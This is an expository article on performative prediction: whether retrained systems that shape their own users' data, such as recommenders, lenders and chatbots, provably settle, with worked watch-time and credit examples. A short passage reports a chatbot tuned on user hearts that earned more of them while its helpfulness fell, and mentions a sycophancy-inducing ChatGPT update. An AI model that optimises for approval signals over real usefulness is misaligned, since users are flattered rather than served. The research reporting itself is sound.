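# Whether a closed-loop system that adapts to its users can be verified to stay stable under distribution shift

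## What does it mean for a system that adapts to its users to be stable?

In a closed loop, a machine learning system's outputs change how its users behave, and the operator then uses that behaviour to update the system. Recommender systems, credit-scoring models, coding assistants and chatbots all work this way to some degree. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how interacting quantities change over time. In an open loop, the effects of the outputs do not feed back into the system. Feedback can help keep a system stable. A thermostat, for example, is a closed loop, and it keeps a room's temperature steadier than a heater on a fixed setting would. Adaptive software is more difficult because its feedback depends on people, whose responses nobody designed.

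The worry that a prediction may change what it predicts is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, because some forecast between the lowest and highest possible values must then equal the outcome it produces. This does not settle whether a forecaster who keeps correcting past errors would ever reach that forecast, which is the more pressing question for systems that operators retrain every week or every hour.

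### The loop

The operator deploys a model, users respond to its outputs, and the operator collects data on the responses, fits an updated model to those data, and deploys it, which starts the cycle again.

Short-video feeds start playing without a click, so clicks reveal little. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that watch time has become the main engagement signal and that predicted watch time shapes which videos get exposure. The model predicts how long a viewer will watch each video, and the platform favours videos with high predictions, so the logs record how people watched what the model had already chosen for them. This cycle can be quick. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance that trains on user actions as they arrive and sends parameter updates to the live service minutes apart.

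In lending, the feedback loop is slower and closes in more than one place. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely, and the default enters the data for the next model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an outcome feedback loop, and notes that the loop closes only if the lender reuses the outcome, for instance in training. Lenders also learn about repayment only from people who received a loan, so each model's decisions determine what repayment data the next model can learn from. Decisions can also change the person (news recommendations shift a reader's opinions), only the person's measured features (a repaid loan raises a credit score), or who remains in the population. The paper's example of the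 last effect is speech assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so the training data come increasingly from native speakers, and the operator may hardly notice because the people who left no longer send it any data.

Chatbots close the loop through ratings. Users of Meta's assistant can give a response a heart, or "Love" reaction, and roughly 0.1% of responses receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which responses would earn a heart. They then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce high-scoring responses more often, and tested it on live users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Coding assistants can also learn from developers'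 reactions to suggested code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company Cursor can ship a retrained model as often as every five hours.

### Self-caused and outside shift

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data a system meets in use and the data its makers built or tested it on. In a closed loop, the shift can come from outside the system (exogenous) or from the system's own effects (endogenous). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) illustrates both with a hospital example. An ageing population changes the hospital's data whether or not anyone deploys a model, so this shift is exogenous. Endogenous shift occurs when a model that flags patients at high risk of readmission leads doctors to intervene early, which may change how many of those patients return.

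*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, gives a mathematical description of the distribution shift that a model itself causes. It uses a distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The map gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the model has no influence on the data and the problem is ordinary machine learning. The map assumes that only the model changes the data and that the population has no memory. Under the second assumption, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the environment reacts to each model as though it were the first ever deployed. Neither assumption fits a platform whose users form habits and live in a changing world.

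Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax the first idealisation by writing the data at round t as a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share. An operator sees the mixture and has to infer the ingredients. It is easy to infer wrongly, or not to try. The ByteDance engineers justify their fast updates by observing that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next, which is an outside-shift explanation; yet a viewer's next interest may well owe something to the video that the recommender has just played.

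### A platform that predicts watch time

An example from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the loop small enough to compute by hand. A model predicts how many minutes viewers will spend on a video. Part of the actual watch time, the stable signal s, depends on the video alone, for instance on its quality. The rest depends on the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Each extra minute of predicted viewing adds b minutes of real viewing, and b is the feedback strength. If the platform retrains by minimising squared error, its best new prediction is the average watch time under the old one, so that

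f(t+1) = s + b·f(t).

Let s be 2 minutes and the first prediction 0. With b = 0.5, the predictions are 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, and each round closes half the remaining distance to 4 minutes. With b = 1.2, they are 0, 2, 4.4, 7.28 and so on, growing without limit.

After one update both loops stand at exactly 2 minutes, so a trial that stops there would not show which one settles and which one runs away. In real loops, the difference can take much longer to appear. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small language models through up to a year of simulated work, with 30 tasks a day and nightly retraining on the attempts a judge had accepted. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. In another arm, a separate, unchanging model judged the attempts from the simulated user's reactions. For two weeks, four of the five runs in this arm performed about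 as well as models that learned from the true outcomes. They then declined, which a two-week trial would have missed, and by day 60 they were no better than the self-judging models.

The watch-time equation also separates the two kinds of shift. A change in s comes from outside, while the platform contributes the term b·f(t). Suppose predictions have settled at 4 minutes with b = 0.5, and a rival service then draws viewers away, so that s drops from 2 to 1. Watch time falls to 3 minutes in the next round, then to 2.5, then to 2.25, and approaches 2. Of the total two-minute drop, one minute comes directly from the rival and the other from the feedback loop.

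### Four meanings of "stable"

In the weakest sense, a system is stable if it has a resting point, meaning a model that retraining would leave unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces. In the watch-time example, the resting point is the solution to f = s + b·f, which is s/(1 − b). For b = 0.5 it is 4 minutes. For b = 1.2 it is −10 minutes, an impossible watch time, and the predictions move away from it because each round multiplies their distance from it by b. For b = 1 there is no resting point, and the prediction rises by two minutes every round.

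Convergence is a stronger condition because it requires repeated retraining to reach the resting point from any start. The example converges when b is strictly between −1 and 1, and Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for a much wider class of models, provided the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. Engineers who call a retrained system stable usually seem to mean something like convergence, though often they have observed only that the last few versions looked alike.

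Boundedness requires only that the trajectory stay within limits, which may be enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid extremes. A bounded loop may never come to rest. For example, drivers crowd onto the route that a navigation service predicts to be fast, the route slows down, the prediction changes and the drivers leave again. In the equation, a feedback strength of −1 produces 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on forever, although a resting point exists at 1. Boundedness can also be trivially true. Nobody can watch more than 1,440 minutes of video in a day, so daily viewing per person is bounded on every platform, whatever its feedback strength. The claim is informative only if someone has set tighter limits beforehand.

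The remaining meaning of stability is ergodicity. A loop is ergodic if its long-run averages are the same wherever it started. Let b be 0.5 again, and let s jump at random between 1 and 3 minutes from round to round. The prediction keeps changing, but its long-run average is 4 minutes from every start, because the influence of the first guess halves each round. Now suppose a platform promotes a video only when the model predicts more than three minutes, and viewers watch promoted videos for five minutes and others for one. This loop is not ergodic. If the first prediction for a video is 4, the prediction rises to 5 and stays there, but if the first prediction is 2, it drops to 1 and stays there. Both outcomes are performatively stable and bounded, and the platform would find no reason in its own data to doubt either one. Ergodicity would probably matter more to the video's creator than the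 other three properties together.

### Stable, optimal, and good for users

A loop can have all four properties and still serve its users badly. At b = 0.5, the settled prediction of 4 minutes is perfectly accurate, but the platform itself causes half of those minutes, and the equation does not measure whether viewers are glad to have spent them. A stable model is also not necessarily the best available predictor. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is counted.

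In the watch-time example, the stable and optimal models coincide, provided the model's predictions don't affect the random scatter in viewing. They differ in a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. Before each toss, the model sees a feature X, either +1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. The optimal model minimizes the expected squared error, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², so it has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The stable model predicts the same probability that results from its prediction, so it has θ = μ/(1 − ε).

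With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable value is 0.25 and the optimal value is 0.33. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time, which matches the true rate. The optimal model predicts 83%, but this raises the true rate only to 77%. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its more extreme predictions make the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. On a video platform, steering could mean making viewers more predictable, which most people would not consider an improvement to the service.

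Stability is also much easier to certify than optimality. To check stability, an operator can collect data under the current model, fit the best model to them, and see whether it outperforms the current one. To certify optimality, the operator would have to compare the current model with every other model it might have deployed, and current data generally don't show how people would have responded to those. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Passing the stability check also establishes only the first of the four meanings, because a system at a resting point can still leave it permanently after a small push.

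The feedback a system adapts to may be a poor guide to what users need. In Meta's live test, the version trained most strongly on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score, from a separate model of expert annotators' preferences, fell by 16%. The share of its responses containing the word "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave hearts on farewells. Kongsilp found a more extreme case in simulated customer service, where customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. The model that interpreted their reactions did so correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

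### Proof, check and monitor

Once the sense of stability is specified, a claim that a loop is stable can be backed by a proof, a check or a monitor. A proof derives stability from assumptions. For example, if s is constant and b lies between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to s/(1 − b). This holds for every platform that meets the condition, but the proof doesn't show whether a particular platform meets it. A check measures b on a particular platform, with its viewers, and the result is only as current as the data. A monitor runs alongside the system and reports when the assumptions stop holding.

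Software engineers have paired proofs with monitors for some time. Verification before deployment relies on assumptions about the environment that nobody can confirm until the environment is fixed. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore constructs monitors that test these assumptions while the program runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to physical machines controlled by neural networks. Its monitors estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates into a degree of confidence in the whole guarantee. In two case studies, the combined monitors predicted safety violations.

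It is uncertain how far this carries over to a loop that runs through people. A population that keeps responding to the system is an environment that never becomes fixed, and a monitor may detect an alarming change without being able to identify what kind it is. Suppose the platform has settled at 4 minutes and b rises overnight from 0.5 to 1.2. Average watch time goes to 6.8 minutes. It would also go to 6.8 if b had stayed at 0.5 and an outside event had raised s from 2 to 4.8. If b rose, watch time reaches 10.2 in the following round and, by the same equation, never levels off. If s rose, it reaches 8.2 in that round and eventually levels off at 9.6.

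Whether anyone can verify that an adaptive system stays stable under distribution shift therefore depends on three questions. The first is which of the four properties mathematicians can prove, and from what assumptions about people. The second is whether an operator can establish from data that its own users satisfy those assumptions. The third is whether, when the population shifts, a monitor inside the loop can report the failure while there is still time to act.

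## When is the loop proved to settle?

The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition analogous to −1 < b < 1 in the watch-time example, but for models with any number of parameters. The condition depends on three quantities: how sharply the loss curves around the best model, how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the data, and how far the data move when the model changes.

The theorem describes full retraining. In each round, the operator observes the entire distribution of data that the current model θ produces and deploys the model G(θ) that fits it best. The theorem gives conditions under which repeating G leads to a performatively stable model, which is one where G(θ) = θ.

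### The three conditions

The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the error of model θ on a data point z, such as one viewer's features and watch time. The loss is strongly convex, with constant γ, if it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ however the parameters change. Any set of data then has only one best model, and the slope of the average loss grows by at least γ with each unit of distance from that model. A loss with a flat bottom is not strongly convex. Many models then fit the data almost equally well, and a slight change in the data can move the retrained model from one end of the flat stretch to the other.

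Smoothness concerns the gradient ∇ℓ, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, which training follows to improve the model. The constant β limits how much the gradient can change when a data point moves:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Perdomo and colleagues call their condition joint smoothness because it places the same limit on changes in θ as on changes in the data. Full retraining does not need the limit on changes in θ, and the proof in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey uses only the limit on changes in the data.

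Sensitivity is the condition on people. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. If a new model makes every viewer watch one minute longer, W between the old and new distributions of watch times is one minute. W is also one minute if a tenth of the viewers watch ten minutes longer and the rest don't change, so ε can be small even if the model affects a few people a lot. The inequality must hold for all pairs of models, including ones the operator would never consider deploying.

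### Why retraining contracts

One round of retraining turns two models, θ and φ, into G(θ) and G(φ). The proof bounds the distance between G(θ) and G(φ) by comparing the average gradient at G(φ) on θ's data with the average gradient at the same point on φ's data.

On the data that φ produces, G(φ) is the best model, so the average gradient there is zero. (If the best model lies at the edge of the allowed range, an inequality does the same job.) Now replace these data with the data that θ produces. By sensitivity, the distribution moves by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most β. The step from single data points to averages relies on a classical result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The gradient at G(φ) was zero, so on the new data its length is at most

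εβ‖θ − φ‖.

But the best model for the new data is G(θ). By strong convexity, the gradient at any other model is at least γ times that model's distance from G(θ), so at G(φ) its length is at least

γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

The lower bound cannot exceed the upper one. Dividing both by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖, where ρ = εβ/γ.

ρ is the contraction ratio. If it is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times its previous value. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting model. After k rounds, the distance to this stable point is at most ρᵏ times the initial distance. The loop is therefore stable in all four senses.

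Guaranteeing that a resting point exists takes much weaker conditions than guaranteeing convergence. Perdomo and colleagues show that one exists for any finite ε if the loss is continuous and convex and the parameters have a bounded range. They also show that dropping any one of the three conditions for convergence allows loops that never settle.

A weak response also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves, the two models are within 2Lε/γ of each other.

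### What the ratio means in rounds

At ρ = 0.5, the distance to the stable point falls below 1% of its initial value within 7 rounds. This can take 44 rounds at 0.9, 90 at 0.95, and 459 at 0.99. A ratio just under the threshold may therefore be of little practical use. A coding assistant retrained every five hours would complete 90 rounds in under three weeks, but a lender that waits a year for repayment data would need 90 years.

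Retraining more often doesn't necessarily make the loop settle sooner, because a round counts only once people have finished responding to the new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the distribution map doesn't specify how long that takes. They suggest that traffic may adjust to a navigation service within hours, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn how a new scoring model works. The theorem doesn't describe what happens if an operator retrains before people have adjusted.

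### The watch-time loop as a special case

Let the loss be half the squared error, (y − f)²/2, where y is the actual watch time and the prediction f is the only parameter. The slope of the loss with respect to f is f − y. It rises by one for each minute added to f and falls by one for each minute added to y, so γ and β both equal 1. Raising the prediction by one minute moves everyone's watch time by b minutes, provided that the random scatter stays the same, so ε and ρ both equal |b|. With b = 0.5 and a stable point of 4 minutes, seven rounds reduce the prediction's distance from the stable point from 4 minutes to 0.03.

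For this loop, the theorem gives the exact boundary between settling and not settling. For other loops, its condition is often stricter than necessary, because ε, β and γ are worst-case values over all models and data points, and the worst cases may never occur together. Those loops may still settle when ρ is above 1, although the proof no longer applies.

Average feedback strength can mislead in the opposite direction, making an unstable loop look stable. Hardt extends the watch-time equation to the case where feedback strength differs with the features x of a video. If the model is flexible enough to treat each kind of video separately, each kind follows its own equation, with its own stable point s(x)/(1 − b(x)). Suppose b is 0.2 for half the videos and 1.2 for the other half. The average is 0.7, which looks safe, but predictions for the second half grow without limit. The guarantee requires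 the largest b(x) to be below 1.

Changing the units of measurement doesn't help either. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, observe that doubling the scale of the parameters halves ε. It also halves β and divides γ by four, so ρ doesn't change.

### An experiment with simulated borrowers

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They used data on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, with ten features for each person. About 45% of these people had defaulted on a loan. The lender predicts default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex.

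The simulated applicants then try to lower their predicted risk by changing three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they hold. They incur a penalty that grows with the square of the change, so their best response is to move these features from x to x − εθ. A larger ε means a smaller penalty, so applicants change their features more. These changes do not affect whether they default.

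In this set-up γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the proof covers values of ε up to 0.027 at most. Of the values the researchers tried, only 0.01 was within that range. Full retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. They also tested a lender that takes a single gradient step per round instead of refitting the model. None of their values of ε met the stricter condition they had proved for this method, but it still converged for the small ones, which suggests that the theorem is conservative.

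The experiment is much weaker evidence about borrowers. It used real people's features but computed their responses from a formula. Every simulated applicant knows the lender's exact weights and reacts at once by the same rule, which satisfies the sensitivity condition by construction. The results therefore cannot show how large ε is for actual loan applicants. Kehrenberg and colleagues reported in a 2026 survey that they knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map from real deployments.

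### Updating from samples, and deploying less often

Operators have only samples from the data distribution. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples still brings the model within a chosen distance of the stable point if ρ is below one half. But the sample size in their proof grows exponentially with the number of variables. For the credit data, with ten features and one outcome, halving the chosen distance multiplies that size by 2¹¹, or about 2,000.

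Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this growth by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each data point. In their "greedy deploy" version, the operator deploys the model after each adjustment. If ρ is below 1, the expected squared distance to the stable point shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k updates, the usual rate for data that do not react to the model. The proof also requires the limit on how the gradient changes with θ and a limit on the gradient's random variation.

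Feedback slows convergence. The error bound replaces the curvature γ with γ(1 − ρ), and this term is squared. A loop with a ratio ρ of 0.5 therefore needs about four times as many updates as a loop without feedback, and one with a ratio of 0.95 needs about 400 times as many.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, explain intuitively why the method can still approach the stable point while the data move. They compare the gradient on the current data with the gradient on a fixed dataset that the stable model would produce, which nobody has yet. The two gradients differ by at most ρ times the length of the fixed-data gradient. The average update therefore points at most 30 degrees away from the fixed-data direction when ρ = 0.5, and at most 72 degrees away when ρ = 0.95. As long as ρ is below 1, the angle stays under 90 degrees, so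 updates make progress on average. The difference also vanishes as the model approaches the stable point. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao used this idea to extend the convergence results to several other standard training algorithms.

Greedy deploy makes an extreme assumption about how quickly users respond, that the very next viewer behaves as if the new model had always been there. Deploying so often may also be expensive. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore studied a second version, lazy deploy, in which the operator makes many adjustments on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. This approximates full retraining and converges under the same condition on ρ.

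Lazy deploy needs fewer deployments than greedy deploy but more data. Ignoring constants, greedy deploy takes 10,000 data points and 10,000 deployments to bring the expected squared distance down to 0.0001. If the number of data points per deployment grows with the square of the round number, lazy deploy needs only about 100 deployments but around a million data points. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao found schedules in which the number of deployments grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, while the amount of data stays about the same as for greedy deploy. In the simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deploy did better when users responded weakly, and lazy deploy did better when they responded strongly, including in credit-scoring runs with ε = 100, about 10,000 times the proved limit.

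An operator will usually miss the best fit slightly in each round, whatever the schedule. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) bounds how these errors add up in systems of several interacting models, and a single model is the simplest case. If the error per round is at most η, the loop ends up within η/(1 − ρ) of the stable point. In the watch-time example, an error of 0.1 minutes per round leaves the prediction within 0.2 minutes of the stable point at b = 0.5, but only within 2 minutes at b = 0.95.

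### Neural networks

The theorem as stated excludes neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by changing what people respond to. Users hardly ever know a model's parameters, but they do experience the effects of its predictions. If the data depend only on the predictions, the loss has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, and squared error meets that condition however complicated the network is. Their contraction ratio is

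√(C·ε_χ)·M/γ.

Here M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and ε_χ is a new sensitivity constant based on the χ² divergence between distributions instead of the Wasserstein distance. C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become once a model is in use. If C is 3, no kind of applicant can become less than a third as common as before.

The χ² divergence makes this a stricter demand on users. It compares how probable each outcome is under two models, and it is infinite if one model produces outcomes that never occur under the other. Users may therefore change how often they do what they already did, but may not do anything new. The credit experiment by Perdomo and colleagues fails this test because each new model moves applicants to combinations of feature values that nobody had before. The stricter measure is hard to avoid, because Mofakhami and colleagues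 constructed a loop that meets their other conditions and has an arbitrarily small Wasserstein sensitivity, yet retraining alternates between two models forever.

The full result also requires that averaging the predictions of any two models in the class gives the predictions of another model in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property. For them, the paper proves the weaker result that retraining with squared error reaches a neighbourhood of the stable point if the ratio is below one half. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how closely the networks can approximate the ideal predictor. The proof also assumes that each round of training finds the best network available, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

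Mofakhami and colleagues tested the result on a small two-layer network and the same kind of credit data. In their simulation, a rejected applicant copies the changeable features of a random other applicant. The probability of rejection is the network's prediction plus a fixed minimum. The proof holds for such a network if the minimum is above 0.67, and retraining converged as expected at 0.7 and 0.9. But with a minimum of 0.7, every applicant faces at least a 70% chance of rejection whatever the network predicts, so in this simulation the proof covers only lenders whose model has limited influence on who is rejected.

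### Later improvements

Some of the original limits were stricter than necessary because of how they were proved. For a lender that takes one gradient step per round, Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence only for ε below γ/(β + γ), even with very small steps. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues raised the limit to γ/β, the same as for full retraining. Their proof assumed that the stable point is not on the edge of the allowed parameter range, but Lee and Zrnic have since removed that assumption.

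For full retraining, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) removes the constant C from the neural-network ratio by measuring sensitivity slightly differently. It then proves that neither this improved ratio nor εβ/γ can be lowered further, because some loops that meet the conditions converge exactly that slowly. An operator who wants a better guarantee needs a different procedure or stronger assumptions.

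One such procedure trains on a mixture of data from several past rounds. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that an equal mixture of the last two rounds can converge at ratios up to about 1.155 in the prediction-based setting. In the original setting, they showed that no mixture of past rounds can guarantee a factor better than ρ/2 per round. In their credit simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each early deployment. Longer histories helped less and took more memory and time.

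Mixing data from recent rounds helps when each round overcorrects for the last, but it cannot stop a prediction that keeps raising its own target. In the watch-time equation with b = −1, ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 2 forever. Training on the last two rounds instead gives 0, 2, 1, 0.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, which approaches the resting point at 1. With b = 1.2, the same method gives 0, 2, 3.2, 5.12, 6.99 and keeps growing.

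Limiting how far each retraining may move the model does not remove the requirement in Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's proof that ρ be below 1. In a simulation where ordinary retraining oscillated wildly, their limited version found the stable point over a range of settings, but they could not explain this result theoretically because of that requirement. In the watch-time loop with b = 1.2, smaller steps would only slow the growth.

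### What the designer controls

| Condition | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Curvature γ | The designer, through the loss and any penalty on large parameters |
| Smoothness β | Mainly the designer, through the loss; users too, if they produce extreme data |
| Accuracy of each refit | The designer, through the training method and the amount of data |
| Sensitivity ε | Users, together with the way the product acts on predictions |
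| No new kinds of behaviour (neural-network version) | Users |
| A complete response before the next round | Users; the designer can only wait longer |
| No change in the data from outside the loop | Neither |

This division is only approximate. In the credit experiment, β depended partly on how far the applicants had moved their features, so Perdomo and colleagues had to calculate it from the models that retraining produced. Sensitivity also depends on both the design and the users. On the video platform, b reflects how much more prominently the platform displays a video with a high prediction and how much longer people then watch it. A designer can lower b by making the display depend less on the prediction, but adding a cutoff, such as promoting only videos above three predicted minutes, can remove the guarantee because a tiny change in the model can then cause a large jump in behaviour.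 *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such jumps as common in practice.

Curvature is the easiest of these to change. Hardt analyses a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, which turns the watch-time update into (s + b·f)/(1 + δ) and the ratio into b/(1 + δ). With s = 2, b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.8, and a loop that would have diverged settles at a prediction of 6.67 minutes. But viewers who receive that prediction watch for 10 minutes, so the prediction remains a third too low however often the platform retrains the model. A stronger penalty makes convergence safer but the predictions less accurate. To choose a suitable penalty, the designer needs an upper limit on b, which requires knowing how viewers respond.

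## What can be proved when users respond strongly or abruptly?

A single cutoff can keep retraining from ever settling. Suppose a school predicts the same dropout risk, between 0 and 1, for every student, and gives everyone extra help if that risk exceeds 1/2. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that help always works and that every student drops out without it. If the school predicts 0, nobody gets help and everyone drops out, so retraining to fit those data changes the prediction to 1. Everyone then gets help and nobody drops out, so the next retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and this cycle repeats forever.

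Perdomo and colleagues use this mathematical example, without the school, to show that a loop may have no stable model. Whatever θ the operator deploys, the outcomes are all zeros or all ones, so retraining returns 0 or 1 and then alternates between them. The sensitivity ε is infinite because an arbitrarily small change in θ across 1/2 changes the outcome by 1.

The video platform that promotes only videos with predictions above three minutes also uses a cutoff, but it has two stable predictions because promotion makes a high prediction come true. The school has no stable prediction because its cutoff makes predictions fail. Cutoffs like the school's arise wherever someone acts to prevent a predicted harm, as when doctors treat patients above a certain risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites public schools in Wisconsin, where the probability of graduating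 jumps at the cutoff for extra support.

### Strong but continuous responses

For convex losses and bounded parameters, a continuous response guarantees that a stable model exists, but retraining may not reach it, as in the watch-time loop with b = −1. An operator could find that loop's stable point by bisection, using the same information as retraining. Retraining moves a prediction of 0 up to 2 and a prediction of 2 down to 0, so the stable point lies between 0 and 2. Halving that interval gives the stable point, 1.

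*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search of this kind works with many parameters whenever ρ is at most 1. The direction in which retraining moves a model then shows which side of it every stable model lies on, so each deployment rules out part of the remaining parameter range. The running time grows polynomially with the number of parameters and the number of digits of precision. It stays bounded as ρ approaches 1, while the number of rounds that ordinary retraining needs grows without bound.

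Finding a stable model becomes much harder just above ρ = 1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is then PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game (a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Every finite game has such an equilibrium, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in all large games, and most theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

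The proof uses the loss ½‖θ − z‖² and a population that responds to the model θ with the data z = g(θ). The best fit to these data is g(θ) itself, or the nearest permitted model, so a round of retraining does little more than apply the function g. A stable model is then a fixed point of g, and computer scientists already knew how to write hard problems, including Nash equilibria, as fixed points of some function T. The function T may react far too strongly for a ratio near 1. But the population can follow a slowed-down version instead,

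g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

which has the same fixed points as T. If λ is small, ρ is barely above 1. In exchange, the answer has to be more precise, because a model far from any fixed point of T may still look almost stable under g. The hard cases therefore begin at a ratio that depends on the tolerance τ, the largest first-order improvement in loss that a model may leave available and still count as stable. In the paper's sharpest version they begin at about ρ = 1 + 68τ. For a tolerance of 0.001, that is a ratio of 1.07.

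This sharpest version needs only an affine response, in which the data are a constant plus a weighted sum of the parameters, as in the watch-time equation. The stable point of an affine loop is normally the solution to a set of linear equations. The difficulty comes from requiring each parameter to stay between 0 and 1. In a stable model, each may be at 0, at 1 or in between, so d parameters have 3ᵈ combinations, and nobody knows a quick way to identify the right one in every case.

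If someone found a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria, PPAD-hardness would no longer be evidence that a problem takes long to solve. A second result, from Anagnostides and colleagues, would still hold. Suppose an operator can deploy any model and see which model retraining would return. For some loops with ρ slightly above 1, any method needs exponentially many such trials, in the number of parameters, to find even a rough approximation to a stable model.

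When the ratio is above 1, the problem remains tractable only within a narrow band. For a tolerance of τ, the search that rules out regions still works up to a ratio of about 1 + τ⁴. A slower algorithm, published by Diakonikolas in 2025, works up to about 1 + τ. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.01 allows ratios up to 1.00000001 with the faster method and 1.01 with the slower one.

These worst-case results concern populations that the researchers constructed to be difficult, and real borrowers or viewers may well respond more simply. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard the problem is in the standard model of people who alter their features to get a better decision, but suspect it is easier. Still, the results rule out a general theorem guaranteeing that a stable model can be found efficiently for every continuous response.

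### Mixing models instead of choosing one

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, avoids both the missing stable point and the hardness result by relaxing the definition of stability. For each prediction, the operator draws a model at random from a distribution μ over models, and people respond to the model drawn. The distribution is a stable mixture, to within a tolerance τ, if no single model θ′ would have done better on all the data that the mixture generates:

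average loss of the drawn models ≤ average loss of θ′ on the same data + τ.

An equal mixture of 0 and 1 fails this test in the school example. When the school draws 0, every student drops out, and when it draws 1, none does, so the squared error is always 1. A constant prediction of 1/2 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. An equal mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 also produces dropouts half the time, but its error is 0.26, so the constant prediction would have reduced it by only 0.01.

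An operator can arrive at such a mixture without knowing where the cutoff is. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret, its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so regret/T shrinks to zero as T grows. For convex losses, suitable versions of gradient descent have this property even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that responds to each model can be no worse than such an adversary, so the analysis requires no assumption about how people respond. The paper's main theorem is that an equal mixture of all the models that a no-regret learner deployed is stable to within regret/T.

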